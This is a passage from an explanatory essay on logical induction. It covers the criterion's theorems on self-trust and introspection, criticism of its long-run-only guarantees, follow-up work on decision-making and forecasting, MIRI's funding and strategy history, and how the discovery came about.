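where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a positive constant. Every extra 20 bits of complexity lowers the floor by a factor of about a million. If the language includes symbols that the axioms don't mention, these can stand for observations of the outside world. The limit prices then predict sequences of observations at least as well as Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, up to a constant factor. In fact they dominate it strictly, since the semimeasure gives no positive probability to the set of completions of PA.

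A trader can bet on a conditional probability by combining two ordinary bets. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 40 cents, which makes the probability of φ given ψ 30%. A trader can buy one share in "φ and ψ" and sell 0.3 of a share in ψ, and the two payments cancel. If ψ is false, the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader gains 70 cents when φ is true and loses 30 cents when it isn't. This is the same as buying φ for 30 cents with a refund if ψ is false. Any trader that could exploit the conditional prices could therefore make the same gains in the original market. So a logical inductor for PA that conditions on ψ becomes a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom. One could even start from pure logic and condition on the axioms of PA.

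### What takes the place of Gaifman inductivity

If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so a non-dogmatic inductor never becomes certain that a search for a contradiction in PA will run forever.

The inductor can still learn what to expect of the search. Let f be any computable function, for example one that grows as fast as the Ackermann numbers. The statement "The search stops within f(n) steps" is short, because it contains the definition of f rather than the number of steps. Each such statement is false, and PA can refute it with a proof that traces the first f(n) steps of the search. Since the statements can also be written down quickly, the price of the nth one on day n must approach 0 as n grows, usually long before anyone could run the search that far.

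Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any quickly generated list of programs that never halt, the inductor stops expecting them to halt within any computable time limit, though it never rules out that they halt eventually. It treats some programs that halt only after an immense time the same way. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA, a weaker theory, also learns to expect no contradiction in ZFC among proofs up to any computable length. It learns to reject the nth inconsistent theory on a quickly generated list by day n, so it does not simply trust every theory.

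For any question with a deadline, such as whether a program will stop in the next thousand years, this is nearly as useful as the certainty that Gaifman wanted. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a general law is true. The guarantee also holds for each function f separately, and no single day is late enough for all of them. On any given day, the market may still give a high price to the claim that the program stops within some large enough number of steps.

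### Statements about the market's own prices

The paradoxical statement χ is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It has a version χₙ for every day n, and the threshold can be any other price, such as 80 cents.

A logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n approaches 80 cents. If the price were 75 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy χₙ on those days and make at least 25 cents each time, since the statement would be true. If it were 85 cents or more, the statement would be false, and a trader could sell and keep the whole price. The same trades work for any fixed margin around 80 cents, however small.

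Each day the price is still either below 80 cents or not, and χₙ is true only if it is below. By the result on calibration, the fraction of true statements among the χₙ keeps returning to 80%. When it does, the price has been just under 80 cents on about four days in five, and no fast trader can tell in advance which days those will be. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner and asks her how likely it is that "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow". If she grows confident that the claim is true, she has a reason to doubt it, and if she grows doubtful, she has a reason to believe it. She ends up so close to 80% that she can't guess what the scanner will show.

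The inductor does better on ordinary statements about its own prices. If the price of the nth statement on some list is 73 cents on day n, the inductor learns to give nearly 100% to "today's price is between 70 and 75 cents" and nearly 0% to "today's price is between 20 and 30 cents". This isn't guaranteed when the price is almost exactly at the edge of the range, as it is for the paradoxical statements.

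Self-trust concerns later prices, which are quantities, so the inductor needs expected values for them. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues use the average price of the statements "X > 0", "X > 1/k", "X > 2/k" and so on up to "X > (k−1)/k". If k is 10 and the first six cost $1 while the rest cost nothing, the expected value is 0.6. They chose this definition because it always gives an answer between 0 and 1, even if the prices don't yet reflect that X has only one value.

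An inductor learns to make today's price of a statement equal to the price it expects the statement to have later. Suppose a share in φ costs 40 cents today, while a bundle of shares that will pay whatever φ costs a year from now sells for 60. A trader can buy φ, sell the bundle and pocket 20 cents. A year later, it sells its share in φ for the same amount it owes on the bundle, so it keeps the 20 cents whatever φ then costs, apart from small rounding errors. Likewise, a reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet was the murderer should believe it today.

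The strongest result of this kind says roughly that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Suppose a reasoner now gives φ a probability of 30%. If she is asked how likely φ is on the condition that she will later give it more than 95%, she answers at least 95%. She treats her later opinion as better informed than her present one.

The inductor can trust its later beliefs in general and still expect to do better than them on a paradox. Let φ be the claim that φ's own price on some later day will be below 50 cents. Given that the later price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, and the inductor can work this out today. The exact theorem therefore uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. Given only that the later price is extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor assigns φ a probability of about 50%.

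Self-trust in this sense relates today's prices to expectations about later ones. Whether the later prices deserve that trust depends on the other theorems.

### The seventeen requirements

The table uses the 2016 list's numbering. "Met" means that the criterion implies a formal version of the requirement, or that LIA satisfies it.

| No. | Requirement | Result | In what sense |
|---|---|---|---|
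| 1 | Computable approximability | Met | LIA is a program that prints each day's prices. |
| 2 | Limit coherence | Met | The limit prices are a probability distribution over completions of the axioms. |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Met | Linear relations that a fast program can list nearly hold by day n. |
| 4 | Learning of statistical patterns | Met | Statements on a pseudorandom list get its frequency. |
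| 5 | Calibration | Met | The average error keeps returning to 0, and stays there if the frequency settles. |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | Met | Only theorems end at 1, and only refutable statements at 0. |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Met | Every consistent theory with listable axioms keeps some probability. |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | Met | The limit prices dominate the universal semimeasure. |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Met | Conditioning on a new axiom gives another logical inductor. |
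| 10 | Introspection | Met | The inductor learns its own current prices, except at sharp edges. |
| 11 | Self-trust | Met | Today's prices match the expected later prices. |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Met | This is the criterion. |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Impossible | It conflicts with 1 and 2. |
| 14 | Efficiency | Not met | LIA is far too slow to use. |
| 15 | Decision rationality | Not met | LIA doesn't choose what to think about. |
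| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Unclear | Conditional prices can exist for false suppositions, but the theorem on conditioning offers no help with them. |
| 17 | Use of old evidence | Unclear | New traders join over time, as new theories do, but it is uncertain how far the likeness goes. |

### How much the twelve successes prove

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the criterion to meet only requirements 1 and 12. They take the fact that it also meets the other ten as evidence that it captures part of good reasoning about logic. They compare this to ordinary probability theory, which gains support from the number of sensible laws that follow from avoiding Dutch books.

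Ten successes out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because two of the ten, limit coherence and the learning of statistical patterns, led Garrabrant to the idea of gamblers. It would have been surprising if those two hadn't followed from the criterion.

The remaining properties also follow from a few basic trades. Buying a share on one day and selling it on another gives convergence and the results on timing. Holding a combination of shares with a fixed total value gives coherence, belief in theorems, and all the results about halting and consistency. Betting repeatedly on a frequency gives calibration and the result on pseudorandom lists. Collecting ever cheaper shares in a possibility that is still open gives requirements 6, 7 and 8, which all depend on the decision to count gains even if they are large in only one plausible world.

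Introspection and self-trust are also less independent than they look. A price on day n is the output of a program, so an inductor that learns about programs in general also learns about its own prices. Still, these two results seem the best evidence for the criterion. The definition of a trader doesn't refer to beliefs about beliefs. Hintikka and Hilbert had quite different problems in mind when they raised the questions behind these results, and formal systems of proof had failed at the strong forms of self-trust.

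Because some of the results in the table share proofs, it contains perhaps five or six separate successes. The sharing is not itself a flaw, since a unifying criterion is supposed to explain why its consequences go together.

### The objection that nothing follows for any given day

Almost every "met" in the table means "met eventually". A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are replaced with nonsense for any finite number of days, so the criterion alone does not constrain the prices on day 1,000 or day 1,000,000. This matters most for requirements 3 and 4, which were meant to govern beliefs before a proof is found.

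The blogger nostalgebraist gave the fullest version of this objection in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* and defended it in the forum discussion under the name IAFF User 240. The complaint is that the requirements are too weak, not that the algorithm is impractical. The criterion depends only on whether a trader's gains are finite, not on how soon the market corrects the mistake that the trader was profiting from. Each theorem about logical inductors relies on its own traders and takes effect at its own unknown time. At any moment LIA has included only finitely many traders, so we can't tell whether the trader relevant to any particular property has started.

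IAFF User 240 compared two ways of finding where a function equals zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to improve each guess, under suitable conditions. The other method tries all fractions in an arbitrary order. It also comes as close to the answer as anyone likes, but it is "just trolling you", because it satisfies the definition of convergence without doing what people wanted convergence for. Similarly, if someone changed LIA to stop adding traders after some unimaginably large number, the theorems would no longer follow from the criterion, but the prices would stay the same as the original LIA's for longer than anyone will live.

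Several people replied. One, who had written a paper applying a similar idea to forecasting, said that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run, and that logical induction was an existence proof that stronger guarantees could follow. Another commenter found the comparison too generous. A long-run result is encouraging when methods that have it also tend to do well in practice. For logical induction, no program can compute how long to wait for a probability to get close to its limit, and the theorems about earlier probabilities use "eventually" with no limit on how long that takes.

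A third reply, also in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, questioned whether anyone could reasonably ask for more. A single fast trader can check many things at once, including coherence among a growing set of statements, several strategies for finding proofs, and a growing set of statistical patterns. Once the market withstands that trader, it does well on all of them together. There is also no date by which the market can be safe from every trader. Suppose exactly one of a million statements is true and nothing distinguishes them. A sensible market prices each at a ten-thousandth of a cent. Some trader has the true statement written into its program, so it buys that one and multiplies its money by a million, even though the market made no mistake.

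This reply is enough to reject the demand for one deadline that covers all traders, but it doesn't show that the criterion is a good test of a particular algorithm. IAFF User 240 answered that if the framework makes the obvious improvement impossible, that counts against the framework. The critic accepted that a faster version of LIA might work well with a good ordering of traders, but expected the reasons to have little to do with the criterion, which would serve at most as a "sanity check". Judging by the theorems alone, that seems right, because the criterion excludes methods that keep making a detectable mistake forever, but a method can satisfy it and still be useless for as long as anyone will run it.

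The most constructive suggestion in the exchange was to limit how much each trader can gain, instead of asking when it stops gaining. LIA already has such limits. For example, trader number 10, with a budget of $5, can gain at most $98,304. If it gains 5 cents each time it exploits a certain mistake in the market's prices, it can do so fewer than 2 million times. For trader number 1,000,000, the corresponding limit has about 300,000 digits, even if the trader's program is short. Weighting traders by the length of their programs, instead of their place on a list, would lower the limit for a 20-bit trader with the same budget to about $101 million, or some 2 billion mistakes. The criterion requires only a finite limit, of any size. Even the lower limit restricts only the number of mistakes and doesn't show when the last one will happen.

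## What the result has been used for, and whether it counts as a success

Critics and defenders of logical induction mostly agree on what Garrabrant and colleagues proved, but disagree about what the theorems were for. There are at least four ways to judge whether the result succeeded: whether it lets people think more clearly about logical uncertainty than anyone could before 2016, whether researchers have built further theory on it, whether engineers have turned it into a practical method, and whether it has served MIRI's original purpose of making advanced AI safer.

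### Whether the confusion is gone

MIRI bases its case mainly on clearer thinking. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares calls the goal "deconfusion", meaning that people become able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity" is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A twenty-year-old student today can avoid that confusion by learning the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out.

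By this standard it doesn't matter that nobody can run LIA on real problems. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, writes in the same post that MIRI got very excited about logical induction although it had "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering at all". She adds that without the idea of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would look inane. MIRI itself says the result offers "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer.

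Before 2016, one could doubt that any program could assign probability 1/10 to each possible value of a far digit of π, respect logical relations before they were proved, and still become coherent in the limit. The logical induction algorithm (LIA) does all three. But the logical induction criterion doesn't determine how probable the twin prime conjecture was before or after Zhang's bound on prime gaps, because it doesn't constrain the probabilities assigned on any particular day.

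Soares concedes that outsiders have mostly abstract arguments for judging whether MIRI's work brings this kind of clarity. But Soares also stresses that one person can pass the clarity to another, so outsiders can check whether it spreads. Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians is a small piece of evidence that it does. Levine discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots provably cooperate. But FairBot only distinguishes between having a proof and not having one, and a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need some degree of confidence before it finds a proof. Levine presents logical induction as one precise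 way to supply that confidence. Levine states the criterion in a sentence but proves nothing with it, and the open problem that follows is about the lengths of proofs.

The clarity also doesn't seem to have spread far. Mercier and colleagues were still looking for a computable function that learns logically in June 2026, and they don't cite the 2016 work.

### Choosing actions with a logical inductor

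An obvious way to build on the criterion is to design an agent that consults a logical inductor before it acts. In 2017 Garrabrant described two obstacles to this, and both arise even if the inductor meets the criterion perfectly.

One obstacle concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. Suppose that every day it can take $5 or $10, and it picks whichever has the higher expected payoff according to the market's conditional prices. It ought to learn to take the $10. But a bet conditional on an action is void if the agent does something else. Suppose one trader owns most of the money in the market and bets heavily that taking the $10 would pay nothing. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5, so the trader gets its stake back and makes the same bet the next day. The trader never loses money on this false claim, because the agent never tests it. With some logical inductors, the agent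 would keep taking the $5 forever.

Forced experiments solve this case. If the agent takes the option it doesn't favour on 1% of days, chosen so that the market can't predict them, the trader loses money on those days and eventually runs out. This is risky for an agent that makes many decisions, because one of the options may be disastrous. It also leads the agent to the wrong conclusion when the payoff depends on what others expect the agent to do. Suppose the agent receives, on top of the money it takes, $100 times the market's price that day for "the agent takes the $5".

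| The agent's habit | Price of "it takes the $5" | Payoff if it takes $5 | Payoff if it takes $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always takes $10 | 1¢ | $6 | $11 |
| Nearly always takes $5 | 99¢ | $104 | $109 |

In both rows, the experiments show that taking the $10 pays $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and usually gets $11, whereas a habit of taking the $5 would have paid $104. The price doesn't respond to the experiments because the market can't predict when they will happen.

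The other obstacle concerns facts that the agent has already worked out. Suppose it knows whether some distant digit of π is odd or even, but a powerful predictor doesn't know yet. The agent again takes either $5 or $10. If the digit is odd, it also receives $100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the digit been even. The best policy is to take $5 when the digit is even and $10 when it is odd, which pays $5 in half the cases and $110 in the other half, or $57.50 on average. But once the agent knows that the digit is even, it gains nothing by taking the $5, and once it knows that the digit is odd, it can't change what it would have done if it were even. So it takes the $10 every time and averages about $10. Similarly, a poker player who bets only on strong hands wins little with them, because everyone else folds.

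If an ordinary coin toss decided the bonus, the known solution would be updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a whole policy using the probabilities it had before it saw the coin, and then sticks to it. A logical inductor has no such starting point. Its earlier price lists are what it believed after less thinking, and they may not help with the choice it now faces. *UDT1.01*, a later attempt at this problem, replaces the fixed lists with an inductor that holds its beliefs as an algorithm, so that its later self can run complicated queries on it.

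The criterion was exact enough for Garrabrant to show where the agents go wrong in both cases, which is one point in its favour. The two obstacles also show that an agent's beliefs can satisfy the criterion without leading to good decisions.

### A criterion for decisions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer chose not to build on a logical inductor's probabilities, citing Garrabrant's objection about untaken actions as the reason. They know that random experiments would help, but don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomize. They therefore wrote a new criterion that applies directly to decisions and doesn't assign probabilities to statements.

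Their agent faces a series of decisions. For each one, it chooses an option, announces an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward r between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders. They are typically fast programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent meets the criterion if two conditions hold.

- It doesn't overestimate. The average of (estimate − r) over the first T decisions has no positive limit: for every ε > 0, it eventually stays below ε.
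- It has a reason for every hypothesis it keeps rejecting. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have followed its advice on some set of test occasions, and the sum of (r − promise) over those tests must fall towards minus infinity on the occasions when the agent rejects it.

Suppose the agent can take a sure 1/2 or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure 1/2 on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option can't exist here, because taking the sure 1/2 makes the second option worth 1, and taking the second option makes it worth 0. The new criterion gives a clear answer without relying on what the other option would have paid. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends the sure 1/2 and promises 1/2. Its promises are always right, so the agent can reject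 it only finitely often, and the agent's own estimates must eventually be at least 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking the sure 1/2 nearly every time.

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with a large sum only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum behind. The agents learn to leave the smaller sum. They also learn to prefer a certain payoff of 0.6 to a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π, if such digits look random to them. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though each cares only about the current round. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because the theorem allows almost any outcome in which both players get more than they could secure alone.

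Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by holding an auction for every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n, so that one that has lost all its money can eventually bid again. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the allowances in round n total only about 1.64/n, which adds up to about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, so over those rounds it averages at most about 0.012 a round.

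The auction also needs far less computation than LIA. If the hypotheses get time g(t) in round t, the agent needs only g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as anyone likes. But the theory keeps the main weakness of its predecessor, which is that good behavior is guaranteed only in the long run. Before then, the agents may bet foolishly on digits of π for any length of time.

This theory's idea of judging a limited reasoner against every fast rival comes from logical induction. Oesterheld and colleagues call their work "in part inspired" by it, and conjecture that a logical inductor with some added randomness could be used to build one of their agents. They leave open whether a modified criterion would also imply coherence.

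### Forecasting with a market

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, uses the construction itself to forecast sequences when the forecaster may understand only part of what produces them. Suppose every second bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats the one before it, and the remaining bits follow no pattern the forecaster could learn. A Bayesian who considers only complete explanations may have none that fits. Kosoy's forecaster works with incomplete models, each of which is a set of probability distributions. One such model is "every second bit is a repeat". Another might be that each of a noisy sensor's three possible readings always has a probability of at least 10%.

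For each incomplete model, Kosoy describes gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is right and the forecasts keep violating it. As in LIA, a fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the gamblers together make no profit, so each can gain only a limited amount. The forecasts therefore converge to every true model on the list. Kosoy presents this as a generalization of the method behind logical inductors. It replaces theorems with observations and finite price lists with probability distributions over infinite sequences. It does not analyze computing time, so it does not address the computationally limited reasoner for whom Garrabrant and colleagues designed the market.

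Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, deals with the same kind of problem without a market. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even that every second bit is a repeat. Kusum shows that a version with access to a reflective oracle does learn it, and gives a limit on the errors. For a rule that sets lower and upper bounds on the probability of the next bit, let d be the distance between the forecast and the allowed range. Then the expected sum of d² over all time is at most

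(K + C) · ln 2 / 2,

where K is the length in bits of a description of the rule and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the sum is at most about 35, and the forecast is expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, ever.

Kusum borrows one definition from the 2016 paper, a threshold that rises gradually instead of jumping, and compares results on calibration. A logical inductor's average error may keep returning to 0 without converging to it. The error of Kusum's predictor converges to 0 on every sequence, because the predictor sees each outcome before it makes the next forecast. The predictor also needs the oracle, which no ordinary program can replace exactly.

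*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Google, also uses reflective oracles for its theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. So some other theory has grown out of logical induction, but not much, and the people who wrote it were close to the original work. Demski is a co-author of the 2023 criterion, and Kosoy's paper gives a MIRI address. Recent work by people less connected to the original research instead uses reflective oracles, the older tool from which Garrabrant and Taylor got the idea of continuous traders.

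### Practical methods

Garrabrant and colleagues offered LIA as proof that something can meet the criterion, and acknowledged that it runs extremely slowly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies two things the theory would need before it could guide engineering. One is an upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do, since the theorems describe only what it will eventually learn. The other is a usable estimate of how much computing a given task takes. A theory with both could predict the results of some machine learning experiments, making them unnecessary, and might suggest more efficient ways of learning.

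Later theory has not filled this gap. Kosoy does not consider computing time, and Oesterheld and colleagues end their paper by asking whether their theory can help build better real systems. As Levine notes, AI systems have begun to take part in mathematical proof and discovery, often with output that a computer can check. These systems are trained neural networks and did not need a market of traders to do this work.

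The best defense of logical induction is that a good practical learner may come close enough to meeting the criterion for its theorems to hold roughly. Results about idealized learners do sometimes carry over like this, but for logical induction it is still a hope. On the evidence so far, the result fails the practical test, though its developers never expected LIA to pass it.

### Whether it made AI safer

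MIRI's argument for the work doesn't depend on anyone installing a logical inductor in an AI system. In the 2018 post, Soares argues that people could reach very powerful AI by trial and error, without understanding what they had built, but would need exact concepts to point it at a chosen goal. Evolution produced human brains by trial and error, and people use birth control even though evolution selected for having descendants. Soares admits that even explaining "optimization" and "aiming" without talking nonsense takes care. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about electromagnetism, but his notes on them filled hundreds of pages, and the field could build on his work quickly only after James Clerk Maxwell put it into a few equations. Logical induction was meant to be a small step toward similarly exact concepts for systems that reason about mathematics they can't fully check.

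This argument partly persuaded some outsiders. In 2016, after a review of five of MIRI's best papers and results, Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 for a year despite strong reservations. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

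The review is good evidence that the mathematics impressed a qualified reader from outside MIRI, but weaker evidence of the work's value for AI safety. Most of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were still doubtful, and the foundation remained sceptical of the research's value. It concluded only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", partly because the research was so unlike other work on AI safety.

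The doubts were about relevance. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) records a consensus that MIRI's work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. The strongest argument for this view is the record of similar theories. Solomonoff's ideal predictor dates from 1964 and has inspired some researchers, but it is hard to point to a fault in a working AI system that anyone found or repaired with its help. A neural network can be described as a rough approximation to an ideal reasoner, but this description may be too imprecise to show where the network will fail. Half of the 20 years have now passed, and progress has come through deep learning, so the scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

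MIRI's leaders reached a similar conclusion about timing. In January 2024, MIRI said that alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and made public communication and policy its top priority. That June, it announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Demski, who lost a job in the change, described it in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* as the elimination of the team. By December, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

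The decision counts against logical induction on this test, but hardly at all on the others. The June announcement praised the team's "stellar work" and withdrew no claims about what that work had shown. MIRI's leaders had concluded that clearer concepts would come too late.

By September 2026, Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat had resumed the work on a new team at Resolution, which aims to automate alignment research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists logical induction among the results the team wants to build on, though its current projects are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Gillen expects the research to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and thinks that delaying superintelligence matters more. The team hopes that AI will speed up its work, but Gillen doesn't know how much it will help.

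## Which steps were method and which were luck

For researchers who want to repeat this success on another problem, it matters which turning points came from a way of working they can copy and which came from luck, such as a chance meeting. The fullest evidence is Garrabrant's own timeline, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, which runs from June 2013 to the summer of 2016.

### The order of the paper and the order of discovery

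Garrabrant and colleagues present the finished theory by listing seventeen requirements, stating the criterion, giving the theorems that follow from it, and then constructing the algorithm. They call listing requirements "a common tactic" in a field without an agreed solution, since researchers can then look for patterns and conflicts in the list. A reader could easily conclude that someone wrote down the seventeen requirements first and then searched for a criterion that met most of them.

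The discovery went almost the other way round.

| Part of the theory | Place in the 2016 paper | When it came about |
|---|---|---|
| The list of seventeen requirements | First | After the criterion, as part of writing the paper |
| The criterion | Second | February 2016 |
| The theorems about logical inductors | Third | Two on the day of the criterion, most of the rest in the next six months |
| The algorithm | Last | A first version on the day of the criterion |

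From May 2015, Garrabrant was trying to satisfy limit coherence and the Benford test together, which correspond to numbers 2 and 4 on the published list. Yet the paper describes the algorithm as "designed to meet only 1 and 12", which are computability and resistance to Dutch books. Both accounts are accurate. The definition of a logical inductor refers only to traders, so in the finished theory the other requirements follow from number 12. But Garrabrant arrived at number 12 by asking what goes wrong when a method lacks 2 or 4.

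Anyone who uses the paper as a recipe and starts from the printed list has to guess which of the seventeen items implies most of the others, and nothing about number 12 shows that it is the one. Hacking had asked for a weaker Dutch book condition in 1967, and Eells in 1990, but neither found one that worked. Garrabrant didn't have to guess, because he could compare two kinds of failure.

The paper also presents an impossibility result, the conflict between computability, limit coherence and Gaifman inductivity, straight after the list, but Garrabrant never mentions it in the timeline. Sawin and Demski had proved their version in July 2013, five months before Garrabrant and Demski first compared ideas. The result may mainly have kept them from pursuing an impossible goal, which a timeline of what people did wouldn't show.

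### Accidents, and how much hung on them

Garrabrant calls only one event in the timeline lucky. In December 2013 he described his first proposal to Demski, whom he took for "just a smart person at my local Less Wrong meet up" (a gathering for readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI). Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem.

Garrabrant could have learned about Demski's prior without the meeting, because Demski had published it in 2012. But at that point Garrabrant hadn't contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop, and he couldn't have learned from a published paper that a new proposal was "either wrong or equivalent" to an old one. One of the two properties that Garrabrant later set out to combine came from Demski's prior. The meeting probably saved a lot of time and, with so few people in the field, may also have decided whether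 the work continued at all. But people who go to such meetings tend to share unusual interests, so the encounter was less unlikely than it looks.

EvOp, the algorithm that passed the harder Benford test, relied on a lemma that Taylor had happened to prove for a different project. This piece of luck mattered less, because LIA doesn't use EvOp's method. The lemma may have helped mainly by bringing Taylor and Garrabrant together on a paper about forecasting, a month before the idea of gamblers came up.

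When that idea came, Taylor suggested continuous strategies, borrowing from reflective oracles. It helped that people in the same office had just worked on those oracles, but this was hardly an accident, since MIRI studied both topics and both involve a reasoner whose predictions may be about itself.

Garrabrant had also noticed in November 2015 that a predictor that uses a reflective oracle can imitate sleeping experts, which are forecasters who may abstain. Its hypotheses can look up the predictor's overall forecast, so when a hypothesis has nothing to add, it can repeat that forecast and do no worse than the predictor. Kusum did much the same in 2026 with hypotheses that follow a partial rule where it applies and copy the predictor everywhere else. If Taylor had been away that day, someone else at MIRI would probably have thought of continuity before long.

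Garrabrant thought of the gamblers on a walk to work, but much of the idea was already in place. He had been trying for about ten months to get both target properties from one algorithm. The sleeping experts in the November algorithm could already choose when to make a forecast. A gambler can likewise choose when to bet, and he can also respond to the published probabilities without having a forecast of his own. Garrabrant describes the November algorithm as "pretty close" to what goes on in logical induction.

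The remaining step, from forecasting to betting, was the part that one reader of the timeline said seemed to come from nowhere. The reader asked how much it owed to Dutch book theorems, and was told they were "somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important". That answer begins with "I predict", so its writer seems to have been guessing about someone else's thinking. The 2016 paper is better evidence, because in it Garrabrant and his co-authors call Dutch book arguments "a key inspiration" for the criterion. Those arguments were standard material for anyone interested in the foundations of probability, so the insight's timing was a matter of chance but the availability of its ingredients was not.

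The largest piece of luck was that the first thing the researchers found with both target properties already had, according to Garrabrant, "basically all the properties" in the final paper. They worked hard over the next six months to make the theory clean, but didn't have to improve the algorithm much. Their way of working didn't guarantee this. Fallenstein's modification of Demski's prior, for example, had achieved inductive coherence the year before but gave no guarantee about the digits of π.

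Part of the explanation is that Garrabrant generalised. He needed to defeat only two types of gambler, but his definition covered every gambler with a limited amount to lose. Mathematicians often widen a definition in this way, and it often fails because nothing can satisfy the wider version. That nearly happened here, since no computable market can withstand every fast gambler whose strategy may jump. Nobody could have known in advance that a program could defeat every such gambler with a continuous strategy, or that this class would still be wide enough to enforce ten more requirements.

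### What the researchers did on purpose

The Benford test was a deliberate choice. Garrabrant was thinking in general about statements that look random, and chose leading digits "to make it concrete". With this test, he and Demski could reject an attempt as soon as they saw that its probability would settle somewhere other than 30.1%. They had no agreed result that their earlier rescaling proposal was supposed to produce, and they spent roughly eight months on it, mostly trying to prove a conjecture about where it converged, before they gave up.

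The search continued after the algorithm passed the test, partly because Garrabrant still had to write up the result. He expected this to be a chore, so he asked MIRI for a summer job to do it and became a contractor. His first MIRI workshop, in May 2015, included time for writing blog posts, and he began writing them regularly to stay motivated. Around then he noticed that the algorithm's probability for a single statement might never settle. He would have missed this defect, which led to the next goal, if he had set the algorithm aside as a success in March.

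That goal, asking for both properties at once, probably helped more than any other deliberate step. Neither property would have been enough alone. Demski's prior already had one of them, and someone who cared only about the Benford test could have gone on improving sleeping experts. Requiring both ruled out contrived solutions, as Garrabrant had hoped. It also made the February insight possible, which he hadn't planned. That insight was that two failures had the same cause, and only someone thinking about both failures could have had it.

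Making the Benford test harder in December 2015 was also deliberate. Garrabrant passed the new version in January and thought of the gamblers in February. The timing suggests that the harder test helped, although Garrabrant doesn't describe how it led to the gamblers.

Other deliberate steps did not help solve the problem. One was pursuing the intermediate goal of inductive coherence, which produced a paper but, as far as the timeline shows, no part of the solution. When Garrabrant describes what he noticed on the walk, he mentions ordinary limit coherence and the Benford test, but not inductive coherence. A good method can include steps like this, since nobody can tell beforehand which intermediate goal will matter.

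### How near others had come

One way to judge whether a step needed luck is to see whether other people took it independently. Others did find the continuity argument. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, credits the essential idea to Levin in 1976 and says two other groups later rediscovered it. One was Takemura's group, whose version, *Predictions as statements and decisions*, dates to 2004. Garrabrant and Taylor were therefore at least the fourth to find it. Vovk also shows that a forecaster can handle bettors with discontinuous strategies by choosing each forecast at random from a very narrow range, so randomization might have worked if nobody at MIRI had thought of continuity.

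The other rediscovery came from game theory. By 1985 Dawid and David Oakes had shown that no fixed rule can keep a weather forecaster calibrated if the weather reacts to the forecasts. In 2004 Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that a fixed rule can succeed if the tests are continuous. Let f_t be the forecast on day t, and let X_t be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Their rule makes the average of

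w(f_t) · (X_t − f_t)

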